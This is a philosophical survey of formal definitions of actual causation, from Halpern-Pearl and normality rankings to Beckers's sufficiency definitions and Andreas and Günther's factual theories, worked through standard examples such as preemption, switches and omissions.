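The calculation is the same for both stories, so C is a cause in both. The original and updated definitions agree, since they also allow us to hold B at 0. Lewis's 1973 definition gives the same result, because the train would not have been on the right-hand track without the flip and, if we rule out backtracking counterfactuals, it would not have arrived if it had not been on that track.

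These models are not quite isomorphic, because only the first contains A. But if we take the supervisor's readiness for granted, ¬C ∧ A becomes ¬C and the difference disappears. The verdict on the switch is also odd because whatever the engineer did would have counted as a cause of the arrival. If she had left the switch alone, we could hold D at 0 and show that leaving it alone caused the arrival.

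### Default and deviant

One remedy adds information about what is normal. A default value represents how things usually are or ought to be, and a deviant value departs from it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that when people imagine how an outcome might have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional rather than routine. Several philosophers built a similar preference into their definitions.

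Starting in 2004, Peter Menzies proposed testing a candidate cause while holding the variables off its path at their most normal values. People don't normally throw rocks at bottles, so to test Billy's throw we set Suzy's throw to 0, and the shattering then depends on Billy's. People don't normally poison coffee, so to test the antidote we leave A at 1, and survival doesn't depend on the bodyguard.

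Hall's 2007 version lets us return deviant events to their defaults, but not the reverse. We may therefore remove the supervisor's readiness to kill. The death then depends on the trainee's shot, so the shot is a cause. The railway story has no such event to remove, so flipping the switch isn't a cause.

Hitchcock, also in 2007, used defaults to decide when to trust the but-for test. He trusted it if the variables between cause and effect stay at their defaults unless another of them departs from its default. The bodyguard's story meets this condition, since the victim stays alive without the antidote, so the but-for test applies and the antidote fails it. The case of the two rocks doesn't meet the condition, because Suzy's throw would shatter the bottle even if Billy did nothing.

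Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank whole worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete list of the variables' values. They keep the updated definition but add to its but-for step the requirement that the world in which the effect disappears be at least as normal as the actual world.

For the coffee, they suggest rank 0 if it contains neither poison nor antidote, 1 if it contains one of them and 2 if it contains both. They say the antidote is not a cause under this ranking, but the ranking gives the opposite result. The coffee contains only antidote in the actual world and only poison in the comparison world, so both worlds have rank 1, and the rule allows ties. To get the verdict they want, we have to rank poisoning as more abnormal than adding an antidote. The table also ranks the two-rock example by adding 1 for each throw.

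| Candidate cause | Actual world | World without the effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy's throw | Both throw: rank 2 | Neither throws: rank 0 | Cause |
| Antidote, suggested ranking | Antidote only: rank 1 | Poison only: rank 1 | Cause |
| Antidote, poison ranked higher | Antidote only: rank 1 | Poison only: rank 2 | Not a cause |

The rule can also distinguish the trainee example from the switch example. A world where neither assassin shoots is more normal than one where somebody does, whereas a world where the train is on neither track is less normal than one where it is on the right-hand track.

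### A hundred doctors

Normality also helps with omissions. If a gardener fails to water your flowers and they die, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although the flowers would also have lived if she had watered them. Halpern and Hitchcock work through a similar example of Hall's. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is responsible for him but forgets to give him his medicine, and none of the other doctors treats him either. Any of the 100 could have cured him, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test.

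They rank the worlds as follows:

- Rank 0: no doctor is responsible for Billy, and none treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor is responsible for him and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor is responsible for him, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor is responsible for him, and a different doctor treats him.

The actual world has rank 2. A world where doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause of his staying ill. A world where doctor 2 treats him has rank 3, so doctor 2's omission isn't.

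If doctor 1 does remember to treat Billy, the actual world has rank 1 and the world where he neglects his duty has rank 2, which is then too high to use, so his treatment would not count as a cause of Billy's recovery. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this result by using the rank-0 world, where nobody is responsible for Billy. They can do so only because their model has a variable for who is responsible.

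Beckers makes this difficulty more serious with a story. The trainee assassin's victim barely survives and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon removes the bullet. Her supervisor would have operated if she had lost her nerve. The equations are the same as in early preemption, and the trainee surgeon seems to have saved the victim just as clearly as the trainee assassin shot him. But this time the backup is doing what he ought to do, so a rule that only lets us remove deviant events won't let us remove the backup surgeon.

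Beckers uses the story against three definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have changed their minds about whether switches require such a condition. The story is also a problem for Hall's version if his defaults include moral norms. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule would need a variable representing which surgeons were on duty, because a world where two surgeons on duty let a patient die is hardly more normal than one where they save him.

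### Adding the missing variable

The rival remedy blames the model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, describes a solution to the antidote case that he thinks is arguably better than normality. It adds a variable PN for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

- PN = ¬A ∧ B
- VS = A ∨ PN

There was no poison to neutralise, so the actual value of PN is 0. To make survival depend on the antidote, we still have to suppose that the assassin added poison. But the updated definition then requires the victim to survive even if we set PN back to its actual value, and in that case VS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. The antidote is therefore not a cause. Under the modified definition it is no longer even part of a cause, because the assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself when we hold PN at 0.

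Halpern thinks that many counterexamples come from models with too few variables. He argues for this by telling a second story that fits the same equations but suggests a different verdict. In Weslake's example of the lamp, switch A's position seemed irrelevant because A was at 1 and the other two switches matched at −1. But with three switches and three positions, someone could equivalently describe the lamp as being on if no switch is at −1, or none is at 0, or none is at 1.

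Under the second description, the lamp is on because no switch is at 0. If A had been at 0, the lamp would still have been on, but because no switch was at 1. Halpern finds it more reasonable here to call A's position a cause. He adds three variables to the first story for the ways two switches can match, and three to the second for the ways a position can be empty. With these variables, the updated definition gives the verdict he wants in each story.

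Adding variables can also produce wrong verdicts. When two rocks hit the bottle at once, adding the variable BO, for "only Billy's rock hits", wrongly stops Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Adding PN to the antidote model distinguishes the two stories, but adding BO to the two-rock model makes them isomorphic again, because BO depends on the two throws just as PN depends on A and B. We therefore need a reason to include PN and leave out BO.

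### Rules for acceptable models

Philosophers have proposed several rules for what Hitchcock calls an apt model. The table lists the main ones, each with something it excludes.

| Rule | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| Different variables must not represent logically related events. | One variable for Martha's saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly |
| The values of a variable must exclude one another. | A single variable for whose rock hits the bottle, since both might |
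| The values must cover all the relevant alternatives. | A variable for whether Suzy throws a rock, if she might have thrown a brick |
| The values must be ones we are willing to take seriously. | The Queen's watering your flowers |
| The values must describe things as they are in themselves. | "Only Billy's rock hits" |
| Adding variables must not overturn the verdict. | A model with only Suzy's throw and the shattering |
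| The model must capture the essential structure of the situation. | The antidote story without a variable for neutralisation |

Halpern and Hitchcock justify such rules by showing how a bad choice of variables misleads us about interventions. For example, no intervention could make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". They also criticise Halpern and Pearl's model of Bennett's forest fire, which used one variable for no fire, an early fire or a late one. In their version of the story, a careless camper goes camping in June and starts a fire, unless there was a fire in May. The single-variable model implies that starting a fire in June would cause him to have gone camping at the beginning of the month. With F₁ for a fire in May, F₂ for one in June and C for the camping trip, the equations are C = ¬F₁ and F₂ = C ∧ ¬F₁, so a June fire does not affect the trip.

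They apply the first rule to the railway as well. Variables for the train's being on each track are arguably not independent, because a train can't be on both at once. That seems right, but the calculation that made the switch a cause put the train on neither track, which is possible if it derails. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest using variables for whether each track is blocked. Let S = 1 if the engineer flips the switch, which in this version sends the train left, and let LB and RB be 1 if something blocks the left or right track. The train arrives (T = 1) under this equation:

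T = (S ∧ ¬LB) ∨ (¬S ∧ ¬RB)

Neither track is actually blocked. Under the updated definition, flipping the switch is still a cause, because the definition lets us suppose that the right-hand track was blocked. Normality can rule out that supposition. The modified definition doesn't need normality here, because it requires us to leave both tracks clear. The train then arrives whether or not the switch is flipped, so flipping it is not a cause. Changing the variables has therefore reversed the modified definition's verdict.

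The rule about describing things as they are in themselves comes from *Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer 2017). The rule gives a reason to treat the two extra variables differently, because a chemical reaction happens in the coffee, whereas "only Billy's rock hits" describes his rock partly by what Suzy's rock doesn't do.

### Is "essential structure" circular?

Hitchcock proposed in 2007 that a model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the essential structure is presumably causal structure, which would make the rule circular for anyone who wants to reduce causation to something else.

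Whether the rule is circular for other people depends on which causal facts it requires. It would be useless to everyone if we had to know whether the antidote saved the victim before we could build the model. But we can justify including PN by knowing that the antidote works by reacting with poison, which doesn't settle whether a reaction took place in this cup. Halpern and Hitchcock's equations already contain general knowledge of this kind, so Halpern and Hitchcock can use the rule without circularity, while Lewis and Hall could not.

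The rule is still vague because, as McDonald complains, it doesn't specify which structure is essential. She proposes replacing it with a requirement to include variables that partially mediate between others. In the usual sense, a partial mediator carries some but not all of one variable's influence on another. PN is a partial mediator, because the poison affects the victim directly and also gives the antidote something to neutralise. But so is BO, since Suzy's throw affects the bottle both directly and through BO. If the requirement uses this sense, it would need another rule to exclude BO.

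### Can the verdict keep changing?

If one extra variable can reverse a verdict, another might reverse it back. Halpern studied this using what he calls conservative extensions. A larger model conservatively extends a smaller one if it adds variables and every intervention on the old variables has the same effect on those variables in both models.

He proved that even under this restriction the updated definition can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" forever. Take two unrelated events, P and Q, that both happen. The construction goes as follows:

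- Add a variable X whose actual value is 1, and let Q fail to happen only if P and X are both 0. If we suppose that X = 0, Q depends on P, so P is now a cause of Q.
- Add a variable Y with the equation Y = X. Let Q fail if P, X and Y are all 0, and also if P = 1 while X and Y differ. If we suppose that X = 0 and return Y to its actual value of 1, then X and Y differ, and Q fails although P happened. P is no longer a cause.
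- Repeat both steps with a new X and Y.

The modified definition blocks the first step, because it doesn't let us suppose that X = 0. It is still sensitive to added variables, as PN and BO show.

Halpern finds the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it matters much in practice, because the extra variables have to take abnormal values. He proved that normality can stop the alternation. He assumes that no world where a new variable departs from its equation is as normal as the actual world. A single event that wasn't a cause in the smaller model then can't become one in the larger model. Adding variables may still turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more can't turn it back.

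He admits that this assumption is strong. We usually show that Suzy's throw was a cause by considering a world where neither child throws. That world differs from what happened, but we don't think of it as abnormal. To rule out the new variables, we have to assume that their actual values were also their normal ones. This seems reasonable for background facts that nobody had thought to mention, but less so for something unusual that we had overlooked.

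Halpern and Hitchcock had earlier suspected that added variables change a verdict only if they create new paths, but they left the mathematics to others. In the three-variable model of the bottle, one path runs from each throw to the shattering. Adding variables for the two hits creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her rock hitting the bottle to Billy's rock missing it. PN and BO both create a new path, so we can use the test to spot variables that may matter, but not to decide whether they belong in the model.

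### The case against defaults

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blanchard and Schaffer doubt that any single, well-defined notion of normality could give clear verdicts. They also argue that defaults don't solve some of the problems they were meant to solve, and that the isomorphic pairs come from bad models. They think that including the Queen watering the flowers in the gardener model breaks a rule, because nobody takes that possibility seriously, and that the antidote model is too simple.

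The second diagnosis is more convincing than the first, because neutralisation is a physical process that the three-variable model leaves out. But we refuse to take the Queen's watering seriously because queens don't normally water other people's flowers and have no duty to. A rule that excludes her on those grounds seems to reintroduce normality through the choice of variables.

Halpern also thinks normality is still useful. In an example from Livengood, a Republican wins easily in a district where Jack and Jill both stay home. Jack would normally have voted Republican but knew his vote wasn't needed, and Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted with the process. In the obvious model, both abstentions are causes of the victory, since each could have helped the Democrat in a closer race. If we treat a Democratic vote as highly abnormal for Jack, only Jill's abstention is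 a cause. Halpern notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

But normality may give the modeller too much freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that someone could reject any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that would support the claim. They reply that we can criticise a ranking, as lawyers do. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and did not meet the legal standard, a court may treat the belt as a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard, the court would blame the force of the crash instead.

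McDonald raises a different objection, that causation is no longer independent of human minds if rules about who may borrow office pens help determine what causes what. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is partly subjective, but maintain that the equations describe objective facts about interventions. Lewis would have rejected even partial subjectivity. He counted both the Queen's omission and the gardener's as causes, and thought we don't mention the Queen's because it is rarely relevant.

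### Who took the last pen?

In an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, participants read about a university department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the office but forbids professors to do so. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later there are none left when somebody needs one. Participants were more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did, although both had done the same thing.

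Each act passes the but-for test, so the equations don't distinguish them. Halpern describes a graded form of the normality rule that ranks causes instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. It compares the most normal worlds in which the effect disappears. For the professor's act, this is a world where he obeys the rule against taking pens and the assistant takes one, while for the assistant's act it is a world where she goes without and he breaks the rule. The first world is more normal, so the professor's act is the better cause.

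Other experiments have found similar effects with different kinds of norm. In one by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, when a man usually left work affected which alternatives people considered when thinking about the causes of his car accident. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different moral views on abortion could disagree about the cause of a miscarriage.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe reported in 2017 that an event that breaks a norm seems more of a cause when both events are needed for the outcome, but less of a cause when either would have been enough. The graded rule doesn't predict the second result. When either event is enough, the outcome is absent only if neither happens, so the rule compares both events with the same world and should rank them equally.

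These experiments give defenders of normality some support, but they don't show that norms help determine what causes what. Blanchard and Schaffer attribute the effect to a bias in how we think. We can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, so that alternative comes to mind first and his act seems more important. Participants may also have used "caused" to express blame, or to pick out the most relevant cause. Comparing the two pen-takers can't distinguish these explanations, since all of them predict that people will name the professor.

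The results weaken the usual way of testing definitions, which is to compare them with intuitions about short stories. If a change in office policy or moral outlook can alter the verdict while the equations stay the same, a mismatch with intuition doesn't by itself refute a definition based on equations. A match also isn't strong evidence for a definition with a normality ranking if someone chose the ranking to produce that match. Beckers adds that there is no consensus about many of the standard examples, and that intuitions can't serve as fixed data when philosophers revise their own.

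## New definitions from 2016 to 2026, and whether they converge

If intuitions about examples can't decide between definitions, a definition needs other support. In 2018, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens tried to build a definition of causation from general principles, using a distinction like Hall's between dependence and production. They held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and that production is necessary but not sufficient. Dependence then implies production, which requires a broader notion of production than Hall's, because on his view a bombing can depend on an escort pilot's shot that did nothing to produce it.

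Beckers then returned to an older idea, that a cause is part of what was sufficient for its effect.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright called a cause a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS), an idea similar to one the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965. Under this definition, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect but would not have been sufficient without it. When both rocks hit the bottle at once, Suzy's throw is sufficient by itself to break the bottle. It is also necessary to the set that contains only her throw, because removing it leaves no conditions to break the bottle. The same reasoning applies to Billy's throw, so both are causes.

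Lewis rejected theories of this kind partly because Billy's throw guarantees a broken bottle even when his rock arrives second. Pearl thought causal models could solve this problem by replacing logical sufficiency with causal sufficiency. According to Beckers's 2021 paper *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Pearl soon abandoned this idea, and he and Halpern instead revised their definitions in response to counterexamples.

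Beckers took the idea up again. To find out whether X = x is sufficient for Y = y, we set X to x and see whether Y takes the value y. He distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by what they require of the other variables:

- Weak sufficiency: Y = y if we leave the other variables to their equations.
- Strong sufficiency: There is a network of variables, including Y, whose values stay the same whatever values we give the variables outside it.
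- Direct sufficiency: Y = y whatever values we give all the other variables.

Each kind has two versions, one that must hold in every context and one that must hold only in the actual context, which gives six notions. Billy's throw is weakly sufficient in every context, because the bottle always shatters if he throws. But it is not strongly sufficient in every context, because his rock doesn't hit an intact bottle if Suzy's has already hit it.

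There are also two notions of necessity. On the contrastive notion, the set would not be sufficient if X had some other value. On the minimal notion, the rest of the set is not sufficient without X. Pairing each of these with the six notions of sufficiency gives twelve definitions of causation. One of the twelve can never be satisfied, and several others are equivalent, so six remain. One of the six is the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which combines weak sufficiency in the actual context with contrastive necessity.

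Beckers rejects four of the others:

- With direct sufficiency, only variables that appear in the effect's own equation can be causes.
- With weak sufficiency in every context and minimal necessity, some events that pass the but-for test are not causes.
- With weak sufficiency in every context and contrastive necessity, Billy's late throw is a cause.
- With strong sufficiency and minimal necessity, anything that is strongly sufficient by itself is a cause, including the flip of the railway switch.

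### The definition he prefers

The remaining definition combines strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. X = x is a cause of Y = y if and only if both are true and there are a set W of other variables, with actual values w\*, and a network N that includes Y, such that:

- If we set X to x and W to w\*, every variable in N takes its actual value, whatever values we give the variables outside X, W and N.
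- For some other value x′, setting X to x′ and W to w\* is not sufficient in this way for Y = y, along N or any part of N.
- No smaller set of the variables in X meets these conditions.

Suzy's throw is a cause, which we can show by letting W be empty and N contain SH and BS. If she throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whatever values we give BT and BH. If she doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, and the bottle stays whole if we set BH = 0.

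Billy's throw could affect the bottle only through BH, whose actual value is 0. Any sufficient set must then rely on Suzy's throw or her rock's hit, either of which is sufficient without Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

When the rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle shatters if either Suzy or Billy throws (BS = ST ∨ BT). Each throw is directly sufficient for the shattering, and not throwing isn't sufficient, so Beckers's definition counts each throw as a cause by itself. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, each is only part of a joint cause. But if we add the variable BO for "only Billy's rock hits", Billy's throw stops being a cause under Beckers's definition too, for the same reason as when his rock arrives late.

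Whether the sergeant's order is a cause also still depends on which orders the major could have given. If the major could have ordered a retreat, the sergeant's order is not sufficient without the major's, so only the major's is a cause. If the major could only have ordered an advance or stayed silent, both orders are causes. Likewise, Jane's half-dose of poison is a cause of Bob's death if Julie could not have given less than half a dose, but not if Julie could have given none.

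### Where it does better, and where it doesn't

Beckers defends the definition with cases that all use the same equation for the prisoner's death, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. A loads B's gun, and C loads and fires his own. The cases differ in whether B shoots and why. The table gives the verdicts on whether A's loading of B's gun caused the death.

| What B does | Updated Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Beckers |
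|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots, independently of C | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Shoots because C shoots | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Shoots, which makes C shoot | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Doesn't shoot, independently of C | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Doesn't shoot because C shoots | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Doesn't shoot, which makes C shoot | Cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |

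Under Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause if and only if somebody fires it. Neither of the other definitions implies this simple, attractive rule.

Another argument comes from a 2018 paper by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in shooting a victim, and any one shot would have been enough to kill. Without the leader's decision, the victim would have lived, so the modified definition counts only the leader as a cause. Beckers's definition also counts every member who fired, as a court would surely want.

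Beckers's third argument, about an example where five people at a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay, does not work. Halpern wanted only the first two votes, both for going, to count as causes. Under the modified definition, the votes for staying are also parts of causes. Beckers says his own definition picks out only the first two votes, but it also counts the votes for staying.

The first person's vote to go and the last three people's votes to stay are together sufficient for everybody to go, however the second person votes. If the second person votes to go, the first two agree and everybody goes. If the second person votes to stay, the last four agree, so the first person's vote decides and everybody goes. If the third person's vote is changed to going, the four votes are no longer sufficient, because when the second person votes to stay, neither special rule applies and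 the majority's vote to stay decides. The third person's vote to stay is therefore a cause of everybody going.

The railway switch also remains a problem. Beckers gets the usual verdict, that flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival, by using a single variable for which track the train takes. With a separate variable for each track, the flip is a cause under Beckers's definition, because being on the right-hand track guarantees the train's arrival whatever happens on the left, and without the flip the train might be on neither track. The flip is also a cause under Beckers's definition in the model that has variables for blocked tracks, but not under the modified definition.

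J. Dmitri Gallow calls his 2021 theory model-invariant because adding or removing an inessential variable doesn't change whether C counts as a cause of E. Under Halpern's theorem about normality, by contrast, an added variable could still turn a cause into a non-cause. Gallow's guarantee doesn't cover essential variables, and modellers can still disagree about whether to include one of those. On his theory, a cause passes deviant behaviour on to its effect, so he also needs a distinction between default and deviant values.

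### Seven definitions in six years

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven definitions of actual causation between 2020 and 2025. They assign the definitions to competing kinds of theory: counterfactual, regularity and factual. Under a factual theory, we test whether C caused E by adding C to a state that leaves open whether either event happened, then checking whether E follows.

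Andreas and Günther prefer regularity and factual theories. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, they argue that counterfactual theories have moved away from their core idea one counterexample at a time.

Their seventh definition is the factual one. C is a cause of E if both happened and we can select some of the actual facts and some of the model's equations so that:

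- The selection leaves open whether C and E happened.
- It contains as many facts as possible, so that adding more would settle whether C or E happened.
- If we intervene to make the selected facts and C true, the selected equations imply E.
- It includes the equation for every variable that C influences.
- Any other fact we leave out is deviant, unless it concerns a variable that influences C or that C influences.

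In the example of the trainee assassin and her supervisor, we keep the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. We leave out the fact that she was ready to, because the two facts together would imply that the trainee shot. We may leave it out because the supervisor's readiness violates a moral norm. Adding the trainee's shot then implies the victim's death, so the shot is a cause.

In the railway story, the fact that the train did not take the left-hand track already implies that the engineer flipped the switch. But if we leave that fact out, the equations imply that the train arrives either way. No selection of facts satisfies the definition, so the flip does not count as a cause.

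### One condition in three forms

Beckers proved that the seventh definition is equivalent to the fifth, which Andreas and Günther had presented as a regularity theory. The fifth requires only that the selected facts leave open whether E happened, while the seventh also requires them to leave open whether C happened. This extra requirement changes nothing, because the selected facts and C together imply E, so if the selected facts implied C, they would also imply E. The sixth definition differs from the fifth only in how it states the condition about deviance.

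He also proved that the seventh definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one. The seventh requires that the selected facts leave E open, and the counterfactual one requires that E not follow from those facts and the absence of C. These requirements are equivalent because C and the selected facts imply E. If the absence of C and the same facts also implied E, then E would follow whether or not C happened, so the facts alone would imply it.

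*Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) had already shown that the definition is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one. It also gave a fully counterfactual theory with the same verdicts on all the cases Andreas and Günther discuss.

Definitions with the same verdicts might still explain causation differently, and Lewis did not think his theory was the same as a regularity theory merely because the two often agree. Beckers accepts this general point, but replies that the two theories Lewis compared disagreed about some cases, whereas these definitions agree in every model. He adds that Andreas and Günther argued for the factual approach mainly from its verdicts, so they need some other explanation of why the difference matters. This seems to answer their published argument, but it doesn't rule out such an explanation.

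Günther still claimed in the abstract for a January 2026 talk, *Factual Difference-Making*, that the factual approach avoids the problem of redundant causation that counterfactual approaches face. The talk came before Beckers's critique, so it doesn't address his theorem. If the theorem is correct, at least one counterfactual definition avoids the problem equally well.

### Changing verdicts on switches

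Beckers also accuses Andreas and Günther of changing their minds about why the trainee's shot is a cause and the flip of the switch is not.

| Definition | Year | How it separates the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2020, 2021 | By the structure of the equations |
| Third | 2021 | It doesn't: both are causes |
| Fourth | 2022 | By structure, in three different models of the switch |
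| Fifth and sixth | 2024 | By structure in the simplest model, but by deviance in the other two |
| Seventh | 2025 | As in the fifth |

In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) reached the fourth definition by adding a condition to a simpler version that had trouble with some switches. They then criticised Halpern for relying on normality to handle a switch, but their own later definitions rely on deviance for some models of the same story.

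According to Beckers, this leaves the later definitions with two bad options. If they separate the cases by structure, they are wrong about some models of the switch. If they separate them by deviance, they are wrong when the backup is doing what it should. In his example Backup 2, a trainee surgeon operates while her supervisor stands ready. Because the supervisor's readiness follows a moral norm, these definitions don't count the trainee's operation as a cause of the patient's survival.

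The surgeon case is a serious counterexample. The change of mind is less damaging in itself, because people can revise a judgement for good reasons. But if Andreas and Günther have revised these verdicts, their latest definition gains little support from matching the latest verdicts.

Beckers defends rival definitions, so he has a stake in the dispute. In an earlier reply, *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025), he argued that one of their definitions counts an event as a cause of something it has no causal path to, and that nobody could accept this. In the 2026 paper he takes no side on how to model a switch, and his preferred definition yields different results for it in different models.

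### Causation without equations

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate the modified Halpern-Pearl definition so that it applies wherever counterfactuals have a meaning, including in Lewis's possible worlds. On their version, A is a cause of B if:

- A and B are both true.
- There is a true statement C, from some permitted set, such that if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
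- A is minimal, so no weaker statement would do instead.

This definition agrees with the modified definition in every causal model if we permit only statements that a variable has a particular value, or that several variables do at once. In possible worlds that match a causal model, the two definitions agree if we also permit statements that the suspected cause has either its actual value or one particular alternative.

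What counts as a cause depends heavily on which statements we permit. Suppose we permit the statement that either Suzy's rock didn't hit the bottle or Billy's didn't, which is true because Billy's didn't. Halpern and Pass's way of handling "or" in causal models then lets us suppose that neither rock hit it, which makes Billy's throw a cause. If we permit every statement containing "or", everything causes everything, much as in Yablo's example of the throw and the rain in Paris.

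Even the harmless-looking alternatives can change what counts as a cause. In one example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Under the modified definition, his running away caused the explosion, because there was a code he could have entered. Without the extra "or" statements, the answer depends on what he would have entered in the closest world where he stays, so running away was a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, but they prefer the modified definition's answer if the code has only one digit.

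Their version also allows backtracking. If the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't either, the bottle survives in that world, so his throw counts as a cause. Holding the background conditions fixed removes this result, so the ban on backtracking becomes another choice about what to hold fixed.

### When the equations allow more than one outcome

Standard causal models are deterministic, so each context and intervention has exactly one solution. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets a model have several solutions.

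The but-for test is then ambiguous. Suppose Billy sometimes misses, and nothing settles whether he would have hit the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Without her throw the bottle might have survived, but it is not true that it would have. Before we can address preemption, we have to decide whether the test requires that the bottle might have survived or that it would have.

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers extends counterfactual dependence to nondeterministic models and uses it in a new definition of causation. He derived this definition without appealing to examples, yet its verdicts are almost identical to those of his earlier one. That is some evidence of convergence, though both definitions are his.

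Other researchers doubt that causal models are the right starting point. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) instead uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. One of its objections to Beckers's models is that it is unclear how they could represent various features of such a changing world. So researchers who agree that actual causation needs a theory for nondeterministic cases still disagree about what that theory should describe.

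### How far the definitions agree

If convergence means agreement about cases, recent definitions have converged on some cases but not others. The next table compares the results of three of them on the same equations, leaving normality out of the modified definition.

| Candidate cause | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Beckers 2021 | Andreas and Günther's seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when her rock arrives first | Cause | Cause | Cause |
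| Billy's throw, when his rock arrives second | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The trainee assassin's shot | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Either throw, when both rocks hit at once | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| A gang member's shot | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| The flip, with a variable for each track | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| The trainee surgeon's operation | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

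All three definitions give the intuitive answers about ordinary preemption, the problem Lewis's definitions couldn't solve. They disagree about overdetermination, switches and backups that follow a norm. The disagreement about simultaneous rocks wouldn't have troubled Lewis, since he thought nobody had a clear judgement about that case for a definition to match. The disagreements about the surgeon and the gang are harder to dismiss.

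The definitions converge more in form. Beckers's template covers both his own definition and Halpern's, and his theorems connect a regularity theory, a factual theory and a counterfactual theory. Halpern and Pass's definition applies the same test to equations and to possible worlds. In each case, we fix part of what actually happened and ask what difference the candidate cause makes. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what we may fix.

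Nobody has shown that theories about physical processes fit the template, and theories that share a form can still give very different verdicts, as the twelve definitions show. There is least agreement about purpose, the third way in which the work might converge. Even if Lewis and Halpern accepted the same condition, they could have different reasons for doing so and would still disagree about whether it may rely on causal knowledge.

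### A very small sample

Clark Glymour and his colleagues think that even the full set of standard cases is far too small a sample, so agreement on seven cases would not impress them. The ranch example, in which five people vote, shows how many possible cases there are. Five yes-or-no votes can be combined in 32 ways, and a voting rule assigns a yes-or-no outcome to each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

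Glymour and his colleagues proposed looking for reliable indicators of causation instead of a general definition. Dyrkolbotn agrees with much of their criticism but still wants definitions, which he would test against principles as well as examples. One principle is that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was preempted. For example, if we deny that Jane's half-dose contributed to Bob's death, we must be able to say what stopped it. He argues that both main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate this principle.

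Exact methods for identifying causes by computer are slow. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, score each candidate cause by averaging over many sets of facts to hold fixed, instead of searching for one suitable set. They estimate this score by random sampling.

Their example is a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would have made no difference. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore a cause of the rejection, but her credit isn't. With such facts held fixed, the method also ranks her gender above her credit.

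In tests, the scores agreed with verdicts of actual causation on all ten checks, and the method handled larger models than an exact search could. Under certain conditions, a candidate's score is provably positive exactly when the candidate is a cause in Halpern's sense. However, sampling can miss a rare set of facts that would reveal a cause. The tests also use existing verdicts as the standard, so they can't show that those verdicts are right.

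Other researchers still hope for one definition that matches intuition. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, quote L. A. Paul and Ned Hall's 2013 conclusion that "there is no reasonably successful reduction of the causal relation". They offer a definition that they say gives the intuitive answer in all 25 diagrams they tested. But Vervoort and Nikolaev judged the intuitive answer themselves for diagrams that Paul and Hall had not discussed, so the result is weaker than a test against independent verdicts.

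### The comparison with Gettier

Repeated failures to define causation have led some people to ask what the concept is for, as happened with knowledge after Gettier. But once we have a causal model, we can calculate what a definition of causation implies, whereas a definition of knowledge usually contains a word such as "justified", and people can disagree about whether it applies. We can therefore prove that two definitions of causation are equivalent, as Beckers did, or find that a definition doesn't give the answer its author expected, as with the votes on the ranch. People now disagree most about which model to use and whether the answer is correct, and we can't settle either question by calculation.

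### What the concept is for

Hitchcock's distinction between reasoning back from an outcome and reasoning forward from a choice suggests that we can also judge a definition by whether it helps with the task for which we use the concept, rather than by whether it matches our verdicts. Beckers took this approach in his work on nondeterministic models, basing his definition on the role that claims about actual causes play in communicating and learning a causal model.

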